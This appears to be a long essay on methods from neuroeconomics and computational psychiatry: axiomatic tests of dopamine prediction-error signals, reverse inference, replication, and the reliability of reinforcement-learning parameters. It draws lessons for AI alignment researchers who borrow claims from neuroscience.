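Here y is what the person chooses, such as how much of each product she buys. x is the set of conditions that economists normally observe, such as prices, taxes, income and age. ω is everything else that affects the choice, including the state of her brain. Economists usually treat ω as noise. To learn how a sales tax affects spending, they estimate how y changes with x, on average or for different groups of people.

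Neuroeconomists want to know what happens inside f. Brain activity, z, depends on the conditions, so z = Z(x, ω). The choice depends on the brain activity and the conditions together, so y = Y(z, x, ω). Putting the first equation into the second gives

f(x, ω) = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω)

Bernheim gave three reasons why economists might not care about Z and Y. The simplest is that economists have not traditionally asked how the brain produces a choice.

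His second, more damaging reason is that an economist who wants to predict sales doesn't need a brain scanner. Suppose one theory holds that each advertisement raises shoppers' attention to a brand of milk by 2 units, and that each unit of attention sells 3 more cartons. A rival theory holds that each advertisement raises attention by 3 units and each unit sells 2 more cartons. Both theories imply that an advertisement sells 6 more cartons, so the economist can ignore the difference between them. If they implied different sales, she could test them by counting the cartons sold.

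The third, practical reason is that a complete model of the brain would require a huge amount of detail about each person at each moment, and an economist studying a whole market would have to treat most of that detail as noise again. She might get a better answer by studying the relationship between x and y directly.

Neuroeconomists often replied that they could already predict some purchases from brain activity. Bernheim answered with the example of a confused graduate student who wants to predict which grocery store customers will buy milk. The student finds that whether a customer reaches out and takes a carton predicts the purchase almost perfectly. Economists have always been able to collect such data but have no use for them, because reaching for the milk is part of the decision they want to explain. Brain activity during a decision has the same drawback when economists want to know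 how a tax or a price affects what people buy.

Supporters of neuroeconomics also compared the mind to a firm. Economists once treated a firm as a black box that turned labour and capital into products, and they learned a lot by looking inside. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec thought economists could learn from looking inside the mind too. Bernheim replied that economists study exchange between people, which happens inside firms but not inside a mind. He noted that economists had not spent a century building theories of production out of physics and engineering, though they could have.

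Antonio Rangel, a neuroeconomist who often worked with Bernheim, said that the goal of all science is to explain why things happen. Bernheim answered that every explanation stops somewhere. A person who wants to know when a falling apple will hit the ground does not need to know why objects have gravity.

He complained that advocates of neuroeconomics had been vague, but he didn't conclude that economists should ignore the brain. He wanted the advocates to name questions that economists already cared about and describe research that could answer them. He then tried to do this himself.

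One of his examples concerns 401(k) plans, which many American employers offer for retirement saving. Economists want to know whether the plans make people save more, but people who like saving may seek out jobs that offer one. Suppose patient workers save $6,000 a year and impatient workers save $2,000, with or without a plan. If three quarters of workers with a plan are patient, they save $5,000 on average. If only a quarter of workers without a plan are patient, they save $3,000. The plan then seems to increase saving by $2,000 although it has no effect. If neuroscientists could identify a "patience marker" in the brain, economists could compare workers with the same marker and see that those with a plan save no more than those without.

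Brain data might also help where nobody has made a real choice. A company can't observe demand for a product that is not yet on sale, and what people say they would buy is often inaccurate. If people's brains respond to an imagined offer much as they do to a real one, those responses might predict demand better than a survey does. Some of these uses require data that Bernheim called a "very tall order". He expected neuroscience to add to economists' methods without transforming them. In his view, once neuroscience had helped an economist choose the right model, she could discard everything she knew about the brain without losing anything.

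### Three rules for a prediction error

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that the two fields lacked a common language. They tried to supply one by applying the method of revealed preference to dopamine. Their main statement of the idea is *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008).

It is difficult to test whether dopamine signals reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between the reward a person experiences and the reward she expected, because experimenters can't observe either one. They can see that she won $5, but not how rewarding she found it or how much reward she had expected. According to Caplin and Dean's *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice and that expectations follow some learning rule. They then calculate a prediction error for every trial and check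 whether brain activity rises and falls with it.

This procedure tests the theory and the assumptions together, so if the match is poor, the theory may still be right and the learning rule wrong. Even when the match is good, supporters of another theory can adjust their definitions until that theory fits as well. For example, some neuroscientists think that dopamine responds to salience, meaning how surprising or attention-grabbing an event is, and "salience" is no easier to define than "reward".

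A good match can also be misleading. Suppose a person plays three lotteries equally often, with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning $5, and loses $5 if she doesn't win. Her winnings have a variance of 25. The lotteries are worth −$2.50, $0 and $2.50 on average, and these differences account for 4.17 of the variance, which leaves 20.83 for the prediction error. The correlation between her winnings and the prediction error is therefore

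√(20.83/25) ≈ 0.91

A brain region that registered only winnings, and not the odds, would seem to track prediction errors very well. Caplin and Dean found the same problem when they simulated another group's published experiment. They plotted the reward on each trial with two versions of the prediction error, and the three lines were almost identical.

They therefore started from the other end. They made no assumption about how rewarding a prize is or how people form expectations, and worked out what any prediction-error signal would have to look like. In an experiment where people win or lose a fixed sum, it has to obey three rules, or axioms:

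1. If winning produces a larger response than losing in one lottery, it does so in every lottery where both can happen.
2. If winning produces a larger response in one lottery than in another, losing does too.
3. An outcome that was certain produces the same response whether it is a win or a loss.

The first rule must hold because whether a win is more rewarding than a loss doesn't depend on the odds. The second must hold because any outcome is a better surprise when the lottery's expected reward is lower. The third must hold because someone who already knew the result has no prediction error.

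The table gives invented responses for three kinds of signal. A dash marks an outcome that cannot happen.

| Response to each outcome | 0% chance of winning | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A, win | – | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Signal A, loss | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Signal B, win | – | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Signal B, loss | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Signal C, win | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
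| Signal C, loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

Signal A passes because wins always produce a larger response than losses, both responses shrink as the chance of winning rises, and a certain win produces the same response as a certain loss. The uneven steps between the numbers don't matter, because the rules concern only which response is larger.

Signal B responds to surprise of any kind, as a salience signal would. It breaks the first rule because a win produces the larger response when the chance of winning is 25 per cent, but a loss produces the larger response when the chance is 75 per cent. It also breaks the second rule, because raising the chance of winning from 25 to 75 per cent reduces the response to a win but increases the response to a loss. Signal C depends only on the reward received. It obeys the first two rules but breaks the third, because a certain win produces a response of 8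 and a certain loss produces a response of 2.

In symbols, a signal δ is a prediction error if it is possible to write

δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p))

where z is the prize, p is the lottery it came from, r(z) is the reward the prize brings and r(p) is the reward the lottery promised. The function E must rise with the first quantity, fall with the second and have the same value whenever the two are equal. Caplin and Dean proved that when there are only two prizes, numbers that satisfy this equation exist if and only if the signal obeys the three rules. With more prizes, further conditions are needed.

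The proof also limits what researchers can conclude from the size of a response. Any set of reward numbers that keeps the same order fits equally well, so a dopamine response twice as large does not show that the surprise was twice as great. Researchers need extra assumptions to use dopamine as a measure, and in many studies they make those assumptions without defending them.

### The test in the scanner

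*Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the rules to people. Fourteen volunteers took part, and the team excluded two who had moved too much in the scanner. Lecture slides titled *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describe the design. In each trial, the experimenters offered a decoy and a lottery with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of winning $5 and otherwise losing $5. The volunteers practised first, then did up to 256 trials in the scanner. They started with $100, and they kept what they won and paid what they lost on every trial.

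The researchers could not measure dopamine itself, so they used fMRI to record activity in regions that receive a lot of it. In the slides' main analysis of the nucleus accumbens, they located the region by its anatomy rather than by its response. This matters because researchers who search for a patch of brain that responds like a prediction error will probably find one.

Activity in the striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied all three rules. Activity in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded beneath the surface, did not satisfy them. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that no prediction-error model could account for the anterior insula's activity, and that the region might respond to something like salience instead.

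The failure makes the successes more convincing because it shows that real brain data can break the rules. But the study had only 12 participants, and a small sample makes the third rule easier to pass. A region passes if a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss produce the same response, which the researchers check by looking for a statistically significant difference. If the responses really differ but the experiment has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the region will pass 60 per cent of the time. A larger study could reduce this problem by stating in advance how small a difference would count as no difference.

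The activity in the nucleus accumbens satisfied the rules overall, but Caplin's slides also raise the possibility that it was a mixture of two signals with different timing and size. An fMRI scanner can't easily separate such signals. According to Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec, a typical scanner in 2005 could distinguish events a few seconds apart, while the underlying processes take about a tenth of a second.

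Electrodes inside the brain are fast enough. In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) recorded from the nucleus accumbens of six people with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons had implanted there as a treatment. Each patient decided 200 times whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of a gain (25 cents to 1 euro) and a loss (5 cents to 2 euros). One patient's recordings were too noisy to use.

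In all five other patients, the electrical signals after each outcome correlated with the prediction error. A team could have reported this correlation as confirmation, but when Stenner and colleagues examined the parts of the prediction error separately, they found that the signals mainly distinguished gains from losses. Three patients had signals related to the value of the gamble before they learned the outcome, but at different times and frequencies. Only one had such a signal afterwards, and it did not have the form that a prediction error requires.

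This is weak evidence against the 2010 result, because the patients were ill, there were very few of them, and the electrodes record the combined electrical activity of many cells rather than dopamine. But it suggests that the scanner may have combined two signals that the brain keeps separate, one about the outcome and one about expectations. Anyone who borrows the claim that "the human striatum encodes prediction errors" should therefore say that the evidence comes from fMRI.

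Robb Rutledge, who had led the successful test, helped run the one that found no unified signal, which also reflects well on the field. The dopamine laboratories that disagree over TD learning and ANCCR, by contrast, have mostly tested the theories in their own ways.

### Testing every version at once

Critics complain that the dopamine theory has so many versions that one will fit any result. Caplin and Dean's method addresses this complaint because its rules don't refer to learning rates, states or the value of money. If a signal breaks the rules, supporters can't rescue the theory by changing the learning rule or redefining reward. The rules are also so weak that Caplin and Dean expected anyone who believes in prediction errors to accept them, which makes the rules suitable for an adversarial collaboration.

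When a signal fails, the rule it breaks is a clue to what is wrong. Breaking only the third rule suggests that the signal registers reward but not expectations, while breaking the first two suggests that it registers salience. An ordinary comparison of models shows only which one fits best, and all of them may be wrong.

However, a pass proves less, because it shows only that some set of rewards and expectations would make the measured activity a prediction error. In his slides, Caplin asks whether these are "beliefs" and "rewards" in the usual sense, and suggests checking them against behaviour or obviously rewarding events. The method also assumes that a person's rewards and expectations stay constant during the experiment, so boredom or a run of bad luck could produce a false failure.

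Passing the test also does not settle the current dispute about TD learning. The volunteers played lotteries with fixed odds and did not need to learn anything, so the experiment could not show how people form expectations. The rules check only whether a signal has the form of a prediction error, so the claim that the brain learns by TD needs separate evidence.

Researchers still use the method. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) applies the same three rules to people's bodily responses as they learn to fear something. Its reasons for avoiding the usual approach are that brain signals don't rise in proportion to the prediction error, and that different learning models produce estimates so similar that it is hard to tell which model the data support.

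### Reading emotions from brain activity

The anterior insula's failure is relevant to a popular argument from early neuroeconomics. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so. A team led by Alan Sanfey scanned players in 2003 and found that low offers activated the insula. Camerer and colleagues said the insula encodes bodily sensations such as pain and disgust at a smell, and concluded that the response to a low offer clearly has an emotional component.

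This is a reverse inference, meaning an inference from activity in a brain region to a mental process. It is only as good as the region is selective. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that low offers do or do not provoke disgust, and that disgust activates the insula 80 per cent of the time. If the insula is active in only 10 per cent of situations without disgust, then seeing it active raises the probability of disgust to

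0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If it is active in 50 per cent of such situations, the probability rises only to about 0.62. These figures are invented, but the 2010 experiment gives a reason to worry about the second case. If the insula responds to anything salient, it might respond to a low offer because the offer is unusual, even if the player feels no disgust.

Researchers could test whether the region registers disgust or salience by making some offers surprisingly generous. A region that registers disgust should respond much more to the stingy offers, while one that registers salience might respond to both. Asking the players how they felt would also help. Neither check is difficult, but an author who has read only that "the insula is the brain's disgust centre" would have no reason to run them.

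Researchers can make the same mistake with artificial networks. They may find a pattern of activity that appears when a language model makes false statements, then use it as a lie detector. The pattern is good evidence of lying only if it is rare when the model is doing something else, such as writing fiction or expressing doubt.

### Repeated experiments and repeated analyses

Neuroeconomists also had to deal with results that did not replicate. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported in *Nature* that men who inhaled the hormone oxytocin entrusted more of their money to a stranger than men who inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck, Fehr and colleagues published a registered report that repeated the experiment with a much larger sample. They found no effect on trust under the conditions that matched the original. In an unplanned analysis, they found signs of an effect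 on people who are not very trusting, in a different version of the experiment, but said this result needed confirmation.

Fehr worked on both studies, so it would be hard to dismiss the second as the work of a rival who did not understand the method. But this test came fifteen years after the original result. In the meantime, an alignment researcher using oxytocin in an argument about how trust forms could have found conflicting studies through a literature audit and limited the claim.

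A result can also depend on who analyses the data. In a study published by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in 2020, 70 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same fMRI recordings of people deciding whether to take gambles. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and they reached different conclusions on several hypotheses. The organisers also ran prediction markets, in which researchers traded on how many teams would report each effect. Traders, even those who had analysed the data themselves, expected more positive results than the teams reported.

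These results show a limit of preregistration. It stops a researcher from trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked, but readers still see only one of the many analyses that competent people might have chosen. If a borrowed finding comes from one team's analysis of one set of scans, it is worth checking whether the data are public and whether anyone else has analysed them. In the markets, even people who knew these data well were too optimistic, which is a reason for caution when asking specialists whether a brain-imaging result is likely to hold.

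### What alignment researchers can borrow from the economists

Bernheim's demand applies to alignment with very little change. Someone who cites a finding about the brain should be able to name the question about AI systems that it would help to answer. The test for a critical premise already requires the author to consider what would follow if the finding were false. Bernheim's second reason for scepticism is grounds for also checking whether researchers could answer the question without neuroscience. For example, a developer needs to choose between two theories of how people acquire values only if they imply different behaviour in a model trained on rewards, and training the model is then the quickest way to find out which theory is the better guide to AI.

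Caplin and Dean's approach could help test claims about existing AI systems. Shard theorists and their critics disagree about whether trained networks have a single goal or several that depend on context. An agent with a single fixed goal has to obey the rule about tea and coffee. Suppose a simulated mouse reliably goes to the cheese rather than the top right corner in one maze, but to the corner in another maze where both are just as easy to reach as before. No fixed ranking of cheese and corner can explain this reversal, so it would count against every goal that consists of such a ranking, including those nobody has thought of.

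Defenders of the single goal could reply that the mouse values "cheese near a long wall" differently from "cheese near a short wall". With enough such distinctions, any behaviour is consistent. The single-goal account would then have the same problem as the dopamine theory, because the prizes could be described flexibly enough to fit any result. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree before the test which differences between mazes count. They would also need to run each maze many times if the network's choices are partly random.

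The economists wanted to explain people's choices, so they could test a borrowed idea about the brain against what people actually bought or saved, and drop it if its predictions were wrong. Alignment researchers often lack this check, because many of their arguments concern systems that nobody has built, and there are no records of how those systems behave.

Among other uses for brain data, Bernheim suggested predicting demand from brain responses where data on choices were missing. This relies on a stable link between the responses and real choices, which researchers can check on people whose choices they already know. Neuroscience might similarly help fill gaps in data on future AI systems, but the link would then run from human brains to machine behaviour, and researchers can check it only on the machines they have.

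They can at least check it repeatedly. Before developers train a new model, an author could use the borrowed finding to predict how the model will behave and register the prediction. Success with several generations of models would not prove that the finding applies to much more capable ones. But if the predictions kept failing, the author would have little reason to rely on the finding for systems that nobody can examine.

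## How computational psychiatry dealt with unreliable measures

Computational psychiatrists use mathematical models of learning and decision-making to study mental illness. Many of their models are the reward-learning models that alignment writers cite. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, two of the three scientists who reported the dopamine pattern in monkeys in 1997, later launched a journal for the field. In its opening article, *Editorial* (2017), they wrote that the field was still taking its "first baby steps". Researchers hope to use the models on individual patients, which is harder than explaining the average behaviour of a group.

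### From choices to a learning rate

In a typical study, people choose again and again between two pictures, one of which pays off more often. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit task, after the slot machine. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, describe the usual model. Each picture has a value, Q, and after every choice the model updates the value of the chosen picture:

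new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The part in brackets is a reward prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome shifts the person's expectations. Another formula turns the two values into a probability of choosing the left picture:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(Q_left − Q_right)))

The inverse temperature, τ, is high for someone who nearly always picks the option with the higher value and low for someone who chooses almost at random.

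Suppose both values start at 0, τ is 3, and a woman wins 1 point on the left picture. If her learning rate, α, is 0.1, the left value rises to 0.1 and she has a 57 per cent chance of choosing left again. If α is 0.5, the chance is 82 per cent, so choosing left again is slight evidence for the higher learning rate. A computer calculates these probabilities for all of her choices and finds the values of α and τ that make the whole sequence most likely.

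Researchers then look for links between these parameters and illness or treatment. For example, if depressed people learned unusually fast from losses, a drug that slowed this learning might help them. The results so far conflict. Schaaf and colleagues cite several studies that linked learning rates to conditions such as schizophrenia and autism, and about as many that found no difference between patients and other people.

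### Measuring the same people twice

One possible reason for the conflict is that the parameters are unreliable. Test-retest reliability is how closely a measure agrees with itself when researchers test the same people again. A common index is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

A value of 1 means that everyone gets the same score both times, and a value of 0 means that a person's first score doesn't help predict the second. Estimates can fall below 0 by chance. Under one common guideline, values below 0.4 are poor.

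Schaaf and colleagues retested people after five weeks on the bandit task and on a reversal task, in which the better option occasionally changes. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports results for a four-option bandit task, and *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports them for a learning game that people played many times. *EMOTICOM* describes a battery of psychological tests that includes a learning task. All four studies estimated separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes.

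| Task | Reliability of learning rate for wins | Reliability of learning rate for losses |
|---|---|---|
| EMOTICOM learning task | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Reversal task | About 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Repeated learning game | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Four-armed bandit | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In Schaaf and colleagues' study, personality questionnaires had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93, and a short reasoning test had a reliability of 0.60, so the participants were not simply answering carelessly.

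The team also simulated 100 people whose parameters never changed. On the bandit task, reliability for these simulated people was 0.62 for wins and 0.86 for losses, short of 1 because the task provides only 160 choices. Reliability for real people was much lower, so the length of the task can't be the whole explanation. They may have changed strategy between sessions, or they may learn in a way the model does not describe.

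Measures taken from patients are also unreliable. Kalender, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, tested 179 adults, some of whom had a psychotic disorder. Reliability ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for the model parameters and from 0.24 to 0.54 for plain measures of behaviour. The team concluded that the parameters were no more reliable than the behavioural measures.

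The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues developed, measures planning rather than learning speed. In one version, a player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. Suppose her rocket goes to the other planet and she finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same rocket again, but one who plans will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet. Researchers call this model-based planning, and they score it by how strongly a player's next choice depends on the combination of whether she was rewarded and whether the rocket went to its usual planet.

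*Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* (Donegan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier estimates of this score's reliability. One ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. The other ranged from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending on how the researchers analysed the data. The choice of analysis alone could therefore make the same task appear unreliable or highly reliable.

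A measure can also be reliable within a session but unreliable between sessions. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* reports a reliability above 0.9 between two halves of the same session, but only 0.26 to 0.53 between sessions. Longer sessions would do little to improve reliability between sessions for a task like this.

### What unreliability costs

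Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose a learning rate and a symptom have a true correlation of 0.5. If the learning rate has a reliability of 0.4 and the symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, researchers can expect to see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28.

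A weaker correlation takes more people to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a correlation r at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs about

[(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

participants. That is 29 people for a correlation of 0.5 and 96 for 0.28. The next table keeps the questionnaire's reliability at 0.8, except in the last row, where both measures are perfect.

| Reliability of the learning rate | Correlation researchers would see | People needed |
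|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 29 |

A team that based its sample size on the true correlation and recruited 29 people would probably miss the effect. If the team did detect the effect, it would probably overestimate it, because with so few people only correlations above about 0.37 are statistically significant.

Recruiting more people can compensate for an unreliable measure in a study of groups, but it doesn't make a single patient's score more reliable. If the reliability is 0.4 and a patient scores one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that her usual level is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. A doctor who chose a drug based on that score would often be responding to noise.

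### Better fitting

One remedy is hierarchical fitting, which estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, more strongly if that person's data are noisy. Fitting each person separately leaves odd results uncorrected.

Suppose the average learning rate is 0.4 and one man's choices, taken alone, give an estimate of 0.9. If true learning rates have a variance of 0.01 and his estimate has an error variance of 0.03, his own data get a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.4) ≈ 0.53.

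In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, hierarchical fitting raised the reliability of the inverse temperature from 0.08 to 0.42. It raised the reliability of the learning rates less, from 0.12 and 0.16 to the 0.22 in the table.

Joint fitting analyses both sessions together and estimates the correlation between them inside the model. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave five tasks to 548 people online and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Joint fitting raised the average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64. *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports a similar rise, from 0.51 to 0.70, for a smartphone test of inhibition.

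Schaaf and colleagues found no consistent gain from joint fitting. In one of Pike and colleagues' tasks, which measures bias towards the more rewarding of two options, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero whichever fitting method the team used.

The higher figures come from joint models, which are designed to remove measurement noise and so estimate how stable the underlying trait is. A patient who takes the test once still gets a noisy score. Pike and colleagues describe reliability as "good-to-excellent" in their abstract, which is fair for most parameters under joint fitting, but the average under separate fitting was only just above the cutoff for poor reliability. Someone who repeated the phrase without checking the method could easily overstate how well these tasks measure a person.

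### A better game

The other remedy is to redesign the task, as Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) did in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*. The task measures people's tendency to act when they might win something and to hold back when they might lose something. Three independent groups had already found it unreliable, and one had reported a reliability of only 0.10 for the key parameter over 6 to 18 months.

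Zorowitz, Daw and colleagues turned the test into a game about robots on a conveyor belt. Players learned by trial and error which robots to repair and which to leave. In the first experiment, 103 people saw eight kinds of robot and came back up to three times over four weeks. They made the right choice 85 per cent of the time in the first session and almost always in later ones. The robots came in matching pairs, one to repair and one to leave, so a player who had worked out one could deduce the other.

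Reliability falls when practice brings everyone close to a perfect score, because the test can't rank them. If the variance is 4 between people and 6 within them, reliability is 4/10 = 0.4. If practice then reduces the variance between people to 1, reliability falls to 1/7, about 0.14, even though each person is as consistent as before. In the experiment, the two parameters for the tendency to act or hold back had correlations of 0.40 and 0.47 between sessions, although their intraclass correlations were higher, at 0.65 and 0.69.

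For the second experiment, with 110 new people, the team used 24 kinds of robot, showed each kind only 8 to 12 times and broke up the pairs, so players could no longer work out the answers by elimination. Reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 across the parameters. The team had used hierarchical fitting in both experiments, so the improvement came mainly from the new design.

The game isn't ready for clinical use, however. In each experiment, the team excluded about 30 per cent of the people who completed the first session, because they answered carelessly or did no better than chance on the easiest robots. That is reasonable for anonymous online participants, but a psychiatrist can't exclude patients for finding the task hard, and they may be the patients she most wants to understand.

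### What the parameters measure

A reliable parameter may still not measure what its name suggests. If people have a general learning rate, those who learn fast in one task should learn fast in another. Pike and colleagues found no relationship between learning rates in the two tasks whose models included them, though one of these was the task with the unreliable parameters. Inverse temperatures were more closely related across tasks, but the strongest correlation was only 0.23, or about 0.35 with joint fitting.

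Alignment writers should therefore be careful with phrases such as "the human learning rate". When Turner suggested that genes might adjust the learning rate in some brain regions, he meant a property of neurons. The learning rate that researchers fit to someone's choices between pictures may have little to do with that property.

The parameters also predicted symptoms poorly. Pike and colleagues preregistered five predictions about depression, apathy and anhedonia (a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest), and tested each with two measures of the symptom. Two of the ten tests were statistically significant, both with correlations of about 0.1, and in both cases the other measure of the same symptom gave no significant result. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least two of the ten would be significant about 9 per cent of the time. One of the two significant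 results relied on a parameter that the team could not estimate well, and that result disappeared under joint fitting.

Unreliability does not explain results this weak. Correcting a correlation of 0.1 for a parameter reliability of 0.43 and an assumed questionnaire reliability of 0.8 raises it only to 0.1/√(0.43 × 0.8) ≈ 0.17. Pike and colleagues suggest other explanations. Most of their participants were not ill, and symptoms may affect learning only above some threshold. Questionnaires also cover weeks or years of a person's life, while each task lasts half an hour at most.

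The link between planning and compulsivity, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction, has held up better, but it is also small. *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control* reports correlations of −0.11 and −0.18 in two waves of testing with more than 530 people. Donegan and colleagues calculated that a study would need 541 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12. They built a smartphone game and analysed data from 5,005 users. Adding rounds barely strengthened the link between planning and compulsivity, because the early rounds were the most informative. Researchers who lengthen a task to make it more reliable may therefore be adding rounds in which people are acting out of habit.

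In Pike and colleagues' data, sensitivity to reward explained about 1 per cent of the variation in depressive symptoms. These data would give little support to an alignment writer who argued that depression shows what happens to a learner whose reward signal is too weak, and who warned that AI systems trained on weak rewards will become similarly passive. Readers might still take the claim about depression for established science.

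### The Banbury recommendations

In February 2019, about 30 researchers met at the Banbury Center, a conference venue on Long Island, to discuss why so little of this work had reached patients. The agenda, Banbury Center's *Computational Psychiatry* (2019), lists Michael Browning, Michael Frank, Quentin Huys and Martin Paulus as the organisers. Dayan attended, as did clinical researchers, neuroscientists who work with animals, staff of the US National Institute of Mental Health and an employee of the drug company Roche.

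In the meeting's report, *Realizing the Clinical Potential of Computational Psychiatry*, Browning, Carter and colleagues (2020) wrote that promising results had been slow to influence clinical practice or help patients. The group made three main recommendations:

- Improve the measures quickly, through repeated and coordinated waves of testing online and in clinics.
- Use the improved measures in studies designed around clinical questions.
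- Form large consortia that bring different disciplines together.

Researchers have done a good deal of the online testing. Zorowitz and colleagues followed the recommended cycle on a small scale in two experiments, by testing a task, finding out what was wrong with it, redesigning it and testing it again. Jonathan Roiser and Claire Gillan, who were both at Banbury, helped run the studies by Pike and Donegan and their colleagues. But the cycle has been slow. Zorowitz and colleagues collected their data in May and December 2020 and published the paper in December 2025.

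Testing in clinics is harder to organise. CNTRACS, a consortium of American researchers who study serious mental illness, planned to improve the reliability of computational measures in the laboratory and online. Several of its members worked on Kalender and colleagues' study, which concluded that the tasks and analyses need to become more reliable before anyone uses them in treatment. The Banbury group had started from roughly the same position six years earlier.

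### Trials with patients

The most ambitious attempt to answer a clinical question is RELMED, a British research programme led by Huys, with Browning among the grantholders. Patients with depression often have to try several drugs before one works. The researchers hope that different drugs change different parts of reward learning, in which case a learning task might eventually help doctors choose between them. Wellcome's grant summary, *Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms of Pharmacological Treatments for Depression (RELMED)*, says that earlier studies were mostly small and rarely involved patients. It proposes two trials with 516 patients each.

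The first trial began enrolling patients in May 2025 and is due to finish in June 2027. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Reinforcement learning mechanisms of pharmacological treatments for depression* (2024), a third of the patients start on escitalopram, which acts on serotonin; a third on bupropion, which acts mainly on dopamine and noradrenaline; and a third on a placebo. After two weeks, the researchers compare the three groups' learning parameters. The placebo group then switches to one of the drugs.

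With 172 patients in each group, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in the measured parameter. To produce that difference, the drug would have to shift the underlying trait by about 0.47 standard deviations if the parameter's reliability is 0.4 (0.3/√0.4), but by only about 0.38 if it is 0.64. This rough calculation ignores the tests that patients take before treatment, which should make an effect somewhat easier to detect, but it shows why years of work on reliability may be useful here.

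Even a clear success would not show that the task improves treatment. The trial's main outcome is a change in learning, and depression scores are secondary. To show that the task improves treatment, researchers would need to randomly split a new group of patients in half, use the task to help choose drugs for one half, let doctors choose as usual for the other, and compare how many recover.

Other projects are also at earlier stages than this. The Max Planck UCL Centre's *Applied Computational Psychiatry Group* lists a 2020 study of whether patients' decisions about effort and reward are associated with relapse after they stop taking antidepressants. MQ Mental Health, a research charity, advertises a study that aims to build a tool for predicting which treatments will suit a patient, using cognitive tests and clinical and demographic data. Neither project has tested whether patients' health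 is better when their doctors use a model-based measure.

Yip, Barch and colleagues (2023), in *From Computation to Clinic*, pointed to recent evidence that computational methods can predict who will respond to a treatment, but said that progress from computation to the clinic "remains rare". *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry* lists obstacles that include the time the tasks take, their poor reliability, the small number of people with the necessary skills and the expense of validating a test.

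### How checking became routine

Computational psychiatrists found most of these problems themselves, partly because people who build models work directly with people who treat patients or run experiments. Daw helped invent the two-step task and later helped repair a different task. In such teams, a modeller soon hears if a task bores people or if patients can't follow the instructions, and a clinician can ask what a learning rate is before relying on it. Alignment researchers who borrow from neuroscience usually have to go outside their own group for such conversations.

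Shared tasks also helped. When every laboratory invents its own task, a failed replication could always be due to differences between the tasks. Three groups could independently find the same test unreliable because they were all using it, and Zorowitz and colleagues then released the code for their improved version. Pike and colleagues published their tasks, data and models.

These habits also make it easier to abandon an idea. Browning, Paulus and Huys (2022) wrote in *What is Computational Psychiatry Good For?* that researchers in biological psychiatry rarely refute a hypothesis outright, and that topics instead drift in and out of fashion. A reliability of zero is harder to ignore, because everyone using the task can see that a particular number is useless.

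Alignment researchers could run similar checks on claims about trained networks. Suppose a team has a method for scoring how strongly a maze-solving network tends to move towards cheese. The team could first score simulated agents in which it has set the strength of this tendency, and check whether the scores match the settings. It could then score 50 trained networks on two different sets of mazes and check whether the networks rank in the same order. Finally, it could test whether the scores predict behaviour in another environment. If the scores failed any of these tests, the team would have little reason to build a theory of values on them.

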